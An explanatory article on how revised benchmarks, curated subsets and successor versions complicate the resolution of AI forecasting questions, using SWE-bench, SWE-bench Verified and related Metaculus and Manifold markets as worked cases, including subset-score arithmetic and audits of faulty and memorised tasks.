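# When the benchmark changes: revised tests, subsets and successor versions in AI forecasting questions

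## How a test score settles a forecasting question, and how the test can change

Many forecasting questions about artificial intelligence depend on whether a model reaches a stated score on a named test before a deadline. A hypothetical example is "Will any AI model score at least 60% on DeskTest by 31 December?" DeskTest has 100 office tasks, and in October the best model completes 57 of them. In November the maintainers discover that their grading program rejects correct answers on ten tasks. They repair the program and regrade the model's stored answers. Six answers that had failed now pass, which raises the model's score from 57% to 63%. If no better model appears before the deadline, the answer is No on the original test that forecasters saw, but Yes on the repaired test that exists in December.

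The model is the same under both versions of the test. Whoever declares the outcome needs a rule for which version counts, and question writers do not always supply one.

### The parts of a threshold question

DeskTest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a grading procedure that turns a model's answers into a score. The 60% score is the threshold that separates one outcome from the other. The resolution criteria are the written rules for settling the question, including the deadline, and the resolver is the person or body that applies them.

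Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters accept them by taking part. Only its administrators can resolve a public question, and the competition rules give Metaculus sole discretion over the final decision. Besides Yes and No, the administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous, when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it, when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. In both cases, forecasts on the question don't count towards anyone's score. A question whose benchmark has been revised is a candidate for annulment, because everyone may know exactly what the model scored on each version.

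Metaculus lists "that the underlying methodology of a data source will remain the same" among the assumptions that question writers tend to leave unstated, and it recommends writing down what happens otherwise. When administrators judge a source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they look by default for a "functional equivalent", unless the question forbids it. That default gives little help with DeskTest, because the original still exists and whether ten faulty tasks in a hundred make it inadequate is a matter of opinion. Metaculus also advises writers to match a question's title to its resolution conditions and to move tedious detail into the fine print, where a line about versions would normally go.

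The choice of version matters to forecasters because their rewards depend on the outcome. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a Yes/No question, the Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is that probability, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 90% scores +85 if the question resolves Yes and −232 if it resolves No. For someone who held 90% on DeskTest throughout, the resolver's choice of version would therefore make a difference of 317 points. At 99% the two scores are +99 and −564. Tournaments use the Peer score, which compares each forecast with everyone else's and sums to zero on every question, so any points that some forecasters lose because of the choice of version go to others. Prize money is proportional to the square of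 each forecaster's total, provided the total is positive.

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana (M). Traders buy Yes or No shares, and each correct share pays M1 when the market resolves, while wrong shares pay nothing. The resolver is usually the user who created the market. Creators may use their own judgement, though moderators overturn resolutions in exceptional cases. With a good justification, a creator can also resolve to a percentage between Yes and No, which in a dispute over benchmark versions would pay both sides in part. Moderators can cancel a market by resolving it N/A. Traders then get their mana back, and anyone who had sold shares at a profit has to return the gain.

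Forecasters have less at stake in surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of experts. They receive about $167 for each survey they complete, whatever they predict, plus prizes for accuracy once questions resolve. One question is about the highest score any model will reach on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Because the experts answer with a range of scores rather than a Yes or No, a revised test would shift the outcome along the scale instead of flipping it, and every forecast would become somewhat better or worse.

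A survey of forecasts for 2025 by the group AI Digest worked similarly, with 421 participants and five benchmarks. The reward was mainly a place on a public leaderboard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that one organiser took charge of both the resolutions and the scoring method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results, reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath and an outcome of 40.7%. A Yes/No question with its threshold at 40% would have been decided by less than one percentage point. The survey also included a question about a risk category in OpenAI's safety framework, but OpenAI deleted the category during the year and the organisers resolved the question N/A.

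### What a benchmark consists of, and why maintainers change it

The simplest benchmarks are lists of questions with an answer key. More can go wrong in tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into an instruction, a reference solution, an evaluation script and an environment, which is the computer setup where the work takes place. Many of the faults it describes are mismatches between two of these parts, which a reviewer who looks at one part at a time will miss.

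A task's instructions can be wrong. In ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, the instructions for one task were to use a certain data file, but the reference solution read a different one. Reference answers have bugs too. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) re-examined a 2024 test of office work and found that answers about "the last N days" started from a date one day off. The answer key for finding the person with the fewest overdue tasks also left out everyone who had none.

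Grader errors are harder to notice because they make a model's correct work look like a mistake. A second ScienceAgentBench task required molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as text, but the evaluation script searched for drug names. In 56 WorkBench tasks, a model could draw the correct chart and still fail because the grader compared file names, and the file name contained an end date that could reasonably be either of two days.

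A benchmark's environment can change even when nobody edits the benchmark, because software packages get new versions and websites move. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this task drift. They found it in 12 of the 28 tasks that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. Other tasks in the set had memory or disk limits so tight that a correct solution could exceed them.

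Careful review before release can miss many defects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated auditing and deliberate attempts to cheat it, yet within months its users had more than 50 defect reports open. Tu and colleagues suspect that people who write tasks become attached to their own solution and forget to state its assumptions. Better models add to the problem by finding valid solutions that the grader's author didn't anticipate. So a benchmark prominent enough to attract forecasting questions is also likely to be corrected while those questions are open.

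Maintainers may change a test for reasons other than repair. They may want a smaller test because a full run can be expensive, or new tasks because the old ones have been public for years and may have entered the models' training data. A test also stops separating the best models once they all score near the top. Styles and Miller's best agent completed 98% of WorkBench in 2026, compared with 43% for the best agent in 2024.

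### Four kinds of change

An in-place revision changes a benchmark's tasks or grading and replaces the old version under the same or nearly the same name. It usually raises scores, because the fault it fixes is typically a correct answer marked wrong. Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 on both versions of WorkBench, and its score rose from 49% to 57%. The changes that produced this gain affected at most about 14% of the tasks.

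A single revision can raise some scores and lower others. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on the repaired version, 2.1. Most scores rose, but those of the two weakest agents fell, and individual scores shifted by as much as 12 points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents seldom solve in any version, and some repairs made grading stricter by failing work that had wrongly passed. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). Repairs are therefore less likely to change the answer to a question about which model comes first than to one about whether a model passes 60%, at least when the leaders are not close together.

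Correcting a test's labels can also change many individual results but barely move the overall score. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image-recognition tests whose makers had picked images that earlier models got wrong, a method that also picks up wrongly labelled images. After the labels on one set of images were corrected, 26% of the best model's errors counted as correct and 13% of its correct answers counted as errors. Because the model had started with more correct answers than errors, these changes nearly cancelled, and its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

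Which part of the test changed also matters to a resolver. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) points out that maintainers can apply a corrected answer key or grader to saved responses, but a change to the task itself requires new ones. After a task is reworded, an older model has no score on the new version until somebody runs it again. Some maintainers make the versions easy to tell apart. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, gives every correction a new permanent release label and leaves the earlier release unchanged, so a question can name the exact release.

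A curated subset is a set of tasks chosen from a benchmark for a particular property. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a screened portion of the programming test SWE-bench. Choosing hard tasks tends to lower scores. Choosing tasks free of errors tends to raise them, but can lower them if the graders for the discarded tasks accepted bad work, since those tasks gave easy points.

A random subset is a set of tasks drawn by chance from the full benchmark, usually to make testing cheaper. Chance can push its score above or below the full benchmark's, with no bias either way. If a model solves 60% of a 1,000-task benchmark, its score on 100 tasks drawn at random would fall within 4.7 points of 60% about two times in three.

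A successor version is a new set of tasks released to replace an earlier benchmark. Scores usually drop because the makers normally want to make the test harder again. Scores may not drop if the makers also remove faulty tasks, and a later model can score higher on the successor than an earlier model did on the original. Because the tasks differ, a score on one version can't be calculated from a score on the other. Converting between them requires linking, which means running the same models on both tests and estimating which scores correspond.

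All four are changes to the test itself. A tester can also keep every task and grader the same but change the conditions, for instance by allowing more attempts or extra tools. Buchanan and colleagues closed most of a 20-point gap between two software setups running the same model, GPT-5.4, just by extending the time limit.

### From a subset score to the full score

With subsets, unlike successors, there is an exact relation between the two scores. Let a benchmark have n tasks, of which k belong to the subset, and let w = k/n be the subset's share. If the model solves a tasks in the subset and b tasks outside it, its full score is (a + b)/n. Splitting the fraction gives

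(a + b)/n = (k/n) × (a/k) + ((n − k)/n) × (b/(n − k)),

or in words:

**full score = w × subset score + (1 − w) × score on the remaining tasks.**

This holds when every task counts equally and both scores come from the same answers under the same grading. For a benchmark of 400 tasks with a subset of 100, w is 0.25. A model that solves 80 tasks in the subset and 120 of the other 300 scores 80% on the subset and 40% on the rest, so its full score is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

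Rearranging the identity shows when a subset flatters a model:

subset score − full score = (1 − w) × (subset score − score on the remaining tasks).

Removing tasks raises a model's score exactly when the model did worse on them than on the tasks that remain. Suppose DeskTest's maintainers had deleted the ten faulty tasks instead of repairing them. If the model had failed all ten, its score would be 57 out of 90, or 63.3%, which is above the threshold. If it had passed five of them, its score would be 52 out of 90, or 57.8%, and the answer would still be No.

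Often only the subset score is available. The score on the remaining tasks must lie between 0 and 100%, so the full score can be no lower than w × subset score and no higher than w × subset score + (1 − w). For a model with 80% on the subset:

| Subset's share of the tasks | Lowest possible full score | Highest possible full score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 98% |
| 25% | 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
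| 90% | 72% | 82% |

With a 60% threshold on the full benchmark, only the last row settles the question. No score on a subset containing a quarter of the tasks could settle it, because a perfect subset score guarantees only 25% on the full benchmark and a score of zero allows up to 75%.

These are the extremes, and some scores between them are more plausible than others, depending on how the subset was chosen. In the 25% row, if the subset is a random draw, the model should do about as well on the remaining tasks, and the full score is probably near 80%. If curators picked the hardest tasks, the remaining ones should be easier, which points to a full score between 80% and 95%. If they picked the tasks without errors, the model has probably done worse on the rest, and the full score could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Narrowing that range requires running the model on the other 300 tasks.

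## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified: one threshold, two answers in 2024

SWE-bench tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of its 2,294 tasks, whose makers tried to exclude tasks with errors. By the end of 2024, AI systems had reached about 62% on Verified but about 29% on the full benchmark. The answer to a forecasting question about whether AI would pass 50% on "SWE-bench" that year was therefore yes on Verified and no on the full benchmark.

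### How SWE-bench grades a model

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. People open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature, and programmers who have a solution submit a "pull request", a proposed set of changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

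The model receives the issue text and a copy of the pre-fix project, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It must write its own fix without seeing the tests. The grader applies the model's changes and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check whether the problem is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the original fix, to check whether the model has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if all these tests pass. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

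A full run is expensive, so in March 2024 the maintainers released SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. According to SWE-bench's website, they removed tasks whose issue contained images or outside links or had fewer than 40 words. They also removed tasks whose original fix edited more than one file or more than three places in a file, and tasks with tests that check error messages. They then sampled from the remaining tasks.

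Lite turned out easier than the full benchmark, although its maintainers meant to preserve the original difficulty. All six models that Jimenez and colleagues ran on both versions scored higher on Lite. GPT-4-turbo, for example, scored 2.67% on Lite and 1.31% on the full benchmark, and Claude 3 Opus scored 4.33% and 3.79%. They also tried a random quarter of the full benchmark, which was not consistently easier. Claude 2 scored 0.31 points higher on it than on all the tasks when it had to search for the relevant files, and 0.79 points lower when it was told which files to edit.

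### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, one of the risks covered by its safety framework. Its researchers noticed that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which the issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a model had to add a warning that the setting was no longer in use, in the exact words the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

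To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review a random sample of 1,699. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its issue description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if even one reviewer gave either part a 2 or 3, which meant a severe problem, or flagged another major fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. After accounting for overlap and other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI acknowledges that this was probably overzealous, but it accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the rest.

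About 539 tasks passed the review. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 are that long. Long tasks made up about 22% of the reviewed sample, or some 377 tasks, so roughly one in eight of them passed, compared with more than one in three of the shorter ones.

Verified therefore has fewer broken tasks and fewer long ones than the full benchmark, and both differences make it easier. To separate the effects, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar length. Scores were still higher on Verified, most clearly for the shorter tasks, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. Lite and the full benchmark had nearly the same scores within each length category, so Lite's higher overall scores came mainly from its larger share of easy tasks.

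OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-bench team on 13 August 2024, and announced that it "supersedes" the original and Lite. The SWE-bench website still lists all three, each with its own leaderboard. A resolver could cite OpenAI's announcement as a reason to use Verified, or use the original because the question named it and it was still available.

### The same systems on different versions

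An AI system tested on SWE-bench usually consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model search files and run commands. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with several scaffolds. With the best one, Agentless, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with an earlier 16% on the full benchmark.

Other developers published scores for their own systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published results on both versions for two releases of its programming agent, Amazon Q Developer. Genie, an agent from the startup Cosine, ran on a GPT-4o model with extra training. Latent Space's *Is finetuning GPT4o worth it?* reports Genie's score on Lite, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches fine-tuning support for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini* gives its exact scores on the full benchmark and Verified. *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, November 2024) reports scores on Lite and Verified for an open-source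 agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | Full (2,294 tasks) | Lite (300) | Verified (500) | The 1,794 tasks outside Verified (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Agentless | 16% | – | 33.2% | 11% |
| Amazon Q Developer, May 2024 release | 13.82% | – | 25.6% | 11% |
| Amazon Q Developer, next release | 19.75% | – | 38.8% | 14% |
| Genie | 30.08% | 50% | 43.8% | 26% |
| OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 | – | 41.7% | 53% | – |

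The last column comes from subtracting each system's Verified results from its results on the full SWE-bench, which includes the Verified tasks. Genie, for example, solved 690 tasks in all and 219 in Verified, so it solved 471 of the other 1,794. These figures are approximate because a developer's two scores may come from separate runs. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Wang's observation that running the same code on the same problems typically gives different results each time.

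Genie scored about nine points higher than OpenHands on Lite but about nine points lower on Verified, so a question about which system comes first could also have opposite answers on the two subsets. Lite and Verified are different selections from a much larger pool of tasks, whereas the repairs to Terminal-Bench left most of its tasks unchanged and hardly affected the ranking of its agents.

Genie's result also gives some idea of how strict the review was. Of the 1,794 tasks outside Verified, about 1,160 had failed the review, 595 had never been reviewed, and about 39 had passed but were not drawn for the final set. If the 595 were like the reviewed tasks, about 190 of them would have passed, making about 230 sound tasks outside Verified. Genie solved 471 tasks outside Verified, so at least 240 of those must have been of the kind reviewers rejected, which means many such tasks could be solved.

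### The 50% market

One Manifold user asked the question directly in the market *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* ("SWE" stands for software engineering), which covered 2024. The market was small, and its most successful trader made a profit of M41.

After Verified came out, the creator asked traders how they would feel about "changing this to be SWE-bench Verified explicitly". The creator reasoned that Verified had a ceiling of 100%, while some tasks in the full benchmark might be impossible. (OpenAI later found faults in Verified as well.) The market would switch to Verified unless a majority of traders objected. The creator added that "to make it fairer, it should be a majority of people voting NO". This could mean a majority of everyone who replied, or a majority of those who had bet on No, who stood to lose from a move to an easier test.

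The market resolved NO on 1 January 2025, although it would clearly have resolved YES on Verified scores. Ganhotra records that OpenHands was third on the Verified leaderboard on 28 December with 53%, so at least three systems had passed the threshold. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, a market created for the following year, lists the best Verified score as of December 2024 as approximately 62.2%. The creator of the 2024 market therefore almost certainly stayed with the full benchmark, either because a majority objected to switching or because the plan to switch was never carried out.

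The best score on the full benchmark comes from a Metaculus question, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (romeodean, 2024), which asked for the highest result before 2025. The leaderboard early on had an unassisted category, in which the model had to find the files to edit itself, and an assisted one, in which testers told it which files the original programmer had edited. This help raised Claude 2's score from 1.96% to 4.8%.

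The question opened in March 2024, five months before Verified existed, and resolved at 29.38%, a score that identifies the version as the full benchmark. Solving 674 of its 2,294 tasks gives 29.38%. Verified can't produce that score because each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, and the nearest possible scores on Lite are 29.33% and 29.67%. The forecasters had evidently assumed the full benchmark too. The median forecast on Metaculus was 30.9% from 25 people, and the middle half of forecasts fell between 29.4% and 34.8%, far below what agents were already scoring on Verified.

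The result is also slightly lower than the 30.08% that Genie reached in August, so whoever resolved the question did not count Genie. This may be because Cosine reported that score itself, as Latent Space notes. The choice of source changed the outcome by less than a point, whereas the choice of version would have changed it by more than 30 points.

Another market nearly had the same problem earlier in the year. In *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Manifold traders bet on which range the leading score would fall into on 11 October. Genie's score on the full benchmark fell into the 15–35% range, while its scores on Lite and Verified fell into the 35–60% range. The rules specified the SWE-bench leaderboard but not which version. At one point traders gave the higher range a 70% chance and the lower one 26%. Under the creator's rules, the lower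 range would win if the number fitted two ranges, but the creator called this "extremely unlikely" and was presumably thinking of a score exactly on the boundary.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate* left even more open. It required a score on "the SWE-bench benchmark under standard testing conditions" and relied on the first results OpenAI published. OpenAI had helped create Verified and considered it a replacement for the original, so it might never have published a score on the full benchmark.

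### Could the best system have passed 50% on the full benchmark?

The best Verified score of December 2024, 62.2%, corresponds to 311 of the 500 tasks. Half of the full benchmark is 1,147 tasks. A system that had solved those 311 would have to solve another 836 of the 1,794 tasks outside Verified, or 46.6%, to reach 50%, and 837 to exceed it. Its success rate on the tasks OpenAI left out would therefore have to be about three quarters of its rate on the tasks OpenAI kept.

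None of the systems with scores on both versions managed that. Agentless and the two releases of Amazon Q Developer solved tasks outside Verified at 34% to 41% of their Verified rate, and Genie at 60%. If the ratio for the system with 62.2% had been in the same range, its full score would have been between 30% and 43%. This linking is rough because it uses only four pairs of scores, and stronger systems may lose less on the remaining tasks than weaker ones do. But the estimate would have to be off by at least seven points to change the answer, so No was probably right for the full benchmark even if nobody had run the best system on it.

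Quite possibly, nobody had. If its developers did submit a full run, it scored no more than 29.38% by Metaculus' resolution, which would mean at most 20% on the tasks outside Verified. Developers had little reason to pay for a full run, since the maintainers had recommended Lite to anyone who wanted to save computing costs and OpenAI had declared the original superseded. AWS published scores on the full benchmark for both releases of its agent in the table, but when Amazon (2024) advertised the agent in December, it mentioned only the agent's first place on Verified. Neubig and Wang announced results on Verified and Lite.

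The move away from the full benchmark continued after 2024. By June 2025, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, an analysis of who submits systems and how those systems work, treated Lite and Verified as the two main leaderboards. The submission instructions on SWE-bench's website list Lite, Verified and two newer sets, but not the full benchmark.

The top score on an old leaderboard reflects only the systems that people still run on it, so it can stay flat while AI improves. This is a problem for any resolver who stays with the original version of a test. The top systems on the full and Verified leaderboards in December 2024 may have been different, so the gap between 29% and 62% probably overstates how much harder the full benchmark was. The limited competition on the full leaderboard likely made no difference to the 50% market, but it could easily have decided the outcome if the threshold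 had been 35%.

### The 75% question and its edited title

The Metaculus question *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* opened on 16 August 2024, three days after SWE-bench Verified came out. It belonged to a small community on the site, and 11 people eventually made forecasts. Someone later added "[Edit: Verified version]" to the title.

The edit was in place while the question was still open, when Metaculus showed nine forecasters and a median date in late July 2025. It probably dates from the question's first weeks. Someone probably made it because they noticed that "SWE-Bench" had become ambiguous three days before the question opened. On 27 September 2024 the same community opened Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). That title specifies the version and shows no sign of an edit, so the community seems to have settled on Verified by then.

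A third question opened alongside the 90% one. Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) ended in annulment on 12 November 2024, after one person had forecast. The benchmark was probably not to blame. The title asked "when", but the question accepted a probability instead of a date, so the single forecast of 49% had no clear meaning. (The threshold itself was well chosen: Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a best score of 97.00% as of 1 September 2026.)

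The 75% question, whose answer is itself a date, has "Jun 30, 2025" as its resolution date. This is most likely the day when someone entered the outcome, and AI may have reached 75% earlier. Other Metaculus questions use the field this way. The question about the best unassisted score covered 2024 but has a resolution date of 28 January 2025, and the annulled question has the date of its annulment.

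The edit may have been unfair to people who had already forecast, because it changed what they were predicting. In August 2024 Genie was about 45 points short of the threshold on the full benchmark but only 31 points short on Verified, so anyone who had the full benchmark in mind would reasonably have chosen a later date. Metaculus also set a "spot scoring time" of 19 August, so one of its scores uses only the forecast each person had in place then. If the edit came after that, Metaculus scored those forecasts on a version of the benchmark that the title had not yet named.

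However, Metaculus forecasters can revise a forecast at any time without penalty, and each forecast is scored only for the period in which it stands. Someone who saw the edit and responded within days would have lost very little. The edit harmed those who forecast in the first days with the full benchmark in mind and never returned to the question. There can't have been many of them, since the question had only 11 forecasters in total.

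The full benchmark would also have made a poor question. A score of 75% requires solving 1,721 tasks. A system that solved all 500 tasks in Verified and all of the roughly 230 sound tasks outside it would still have to solve almost two thirds of the remaining tasks, which reviewers had rejected or probably would have rejected. Forecasters would have had to estimate how many faulty tasks a model could pass, which is not what most people want to know when they ask about AI's ability to write software.

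The timing of the edit matters more than any of this. If it does date from the question's first weeks, the editor could not have been choosing a winner, because the best systems were still more than 20 points short of 75% even on Verified and nobody yet knew the outcome on either version. The 50% market on Manifold was in a different position after 1 November 2024, when Neubig and Wang announced a score of 53% on Verified. A switch to Verified would have changed the odds before that announcement, but afterwards it would have amounted to declaring the answer Yes. Traders who had bought No shares at prices based on the full benchmark could not have changed what they paid.

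## SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI stopped using it

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, which it had helped create, and it advised other developers to stop too. The 500 tasks and their grading did not change, so forecasting questions about Verified still had a test to refer to, but they might not have a score to use.

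After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, questions about the best score by any model remained fairly easy to resolve, because other companies kept publishing their scores. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools, lists 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April and 80.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Questions about OpenAI's own models now needed a score from an outside tester. A comparison table by R&D World (2026) has "NA" for GPT-5.5 on Verified, but CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026* (2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI ran the model and got about 82.6%.

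Questions that accept only a company's own announcement have no such fallback. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* was to resolve to the laboratory with the highest score in an official press release. It resolved to Anthropic on 31 January, about three weeks before OpenAI's decision. Under the same rules a year later, OpenAI could not win even with the best model, because it had stopped using the benchmark.

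### What the auditors found

The best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported.

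The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 (35.5% of the 138), the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for features missing from the task description. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had other problems.

One task with overly strict tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram tool to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails as soon as the tests try to load.

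OpenAI had checked for both of these faults in its 2024 review, but it missed more of them than outsiders had thought. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

### Why 83.6% was not the ceiling

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. The full share could be higher, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. But any faults in those 362 can hardly limit the top score, because o3 solved those tasks consistently. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and no model would reach 90% or 95%.

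To score higher, a model has to pass some of the faulty tasks. The minimum number follows from assuming that it solves all the others:

| Score on Verified | Tasks solved | Faulty tasks among them, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 425 | 7 of 82 |
| 90% | 450 | 32 of 82 |
| 95% | 475 | 57 of 82 |
| 97% | 485 | 67 of 82 |

OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". A model can still pass the pylint task if it names its function `get_annotation`, a name it might guess or remember from its training data.

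OpenAI had evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered some of the tasks, including its solving 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that such a parameter was added "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django 4.1 did introduce it. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 with known faults, a model that solved them and every task without a known fault would score 89.8%, one task short of 90%.

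OpenAI looked for memorised answers more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to try different prompts. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

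So all three models had been trained on at least some of the answers. OpenAI published its most striking examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can calculate how many points memorization added. It probably helps most on the faulty tasks. A strong model can solve a well-designed task without having memorized the fix, but it may have no other way to get the name of a function that the task doesn't mention. Near the top of the scale, most of the remaining tasks are faulty, so memorization could account for a large share of any further gains.

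Scores soon passed 83.6%. R&D World lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for its successor, Mythos 5, which must have passed about 60 of the 82 faulty tasks. In September, Vals AI listed a score of 97.00%, which requires passing at least 67 of them. One explanation is that the models memorised solutions. Better models may also be better at guessing what a project's programmers would have written, and OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks. Anthropic maintains that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic acknowledges, in footnotes to its Opus 4.7 results, that its screening flagged some problems as possibly memorised.

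Forecasters had good reason to study the share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but it was a poor guide to the scores models would reach. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a market about 2025, one trader argued that scores above 90% were likely if about 3% of the tasks were faulty and unlikely if about 7% were. At least 16.4% were faulty, and models still passed 90%, though not until 2026.

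### The questions at 90% and 95%

On Metaculus, 13 forecasters predicted when models would reach 90% on Verified. The median date was 21 September 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to July 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, about seven months after the median but within that range. Anthropic did not at first offer Mythos Preview to the general public, so a resolver who counted only public models would have had to wait until June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. That date is also within the range.

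Manifold's question *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* accepts a peer-reviewed paper, an entry on the official leaderboard or "another credible source". Traders gave 2026 a 41% chance in December 2025 and 82% the following May. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A strict resolver might hesitate to accept a company's report about its own model as a credible source, but Vals AI's score of 97.00% removes most of the doubt, so the question should resolve to 2026.

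Both questions depended only on whether a model got the required score, not on whether OpenAI approved of the benchmark. OpenAI's criticism is still a reason to doubt that 95% on Verified means what forecasters in 2024 would have taken it to mean.

### The Sonnet 5 market

Manifold's market *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* opened before the model existed. After OpenAI's announcement, a trader posted a link to it and asked the market's creator whether the market would resolve No or N/A if Verified was discontinued and Sonnet 5 never received a score. The trader also asked what would happen if someone updated or renamed the test and scores came out very differently as a result.

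The creator answered only the question about renaming: "if they rename it and Claude gets 85% this resolves no". Manifold then added an AI-written summary of this comment, dated 23 February 2026, to the market's description. The summary went beyond the comment by extending the rule to a test that was "significantly updated" and tying the market to Verified "as it exists at market creation".

That last phrase is a pinning clause, a line in the resolution criteria that fixes the version as it stood on a stated date. It would have kept a score on an easier, repaired Verified from counting. But the summary left some cases unclear. Suppose the maintainers had issued a major update, and Anthropic had then tested Sonnet 5 on the old tasks and reported 86%. The pinning clause suggests Yes, since the old version counts. But the sentence before the clause could mean that the update alone makes the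 answer No.

Traders took seriously the risk that renaming or discontinuation would lead to a No. In mid-March, a trading bot put that risk at 10–15% and bought Yes shares at 36%. The bot also asserted that Sonnet 5 was "already at 82.1%", though the model did not come out until more than three months later. By May the market was at 61%.

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 AI model with coding, safety upgrades*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a score of 85.2% on Verified, averaged over five trials of 500 tasks each. Sonnet 5 therefore passed about 2,130 of 2,500 attempts, about five more than the 2,125 that would give exactly 85%. Since Verified still had the same name and tasks, the market should resolve Yes.

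The main results table in Anthropic's report gives Sonnet 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of Verified, but not its Verified score. The Verified score, 85.2%, appears only in a list on the next page. If Anthropic had left it out there too, the outcome would have depended on the part of the trader's question that the creator never answered.

### Several tests called Verified

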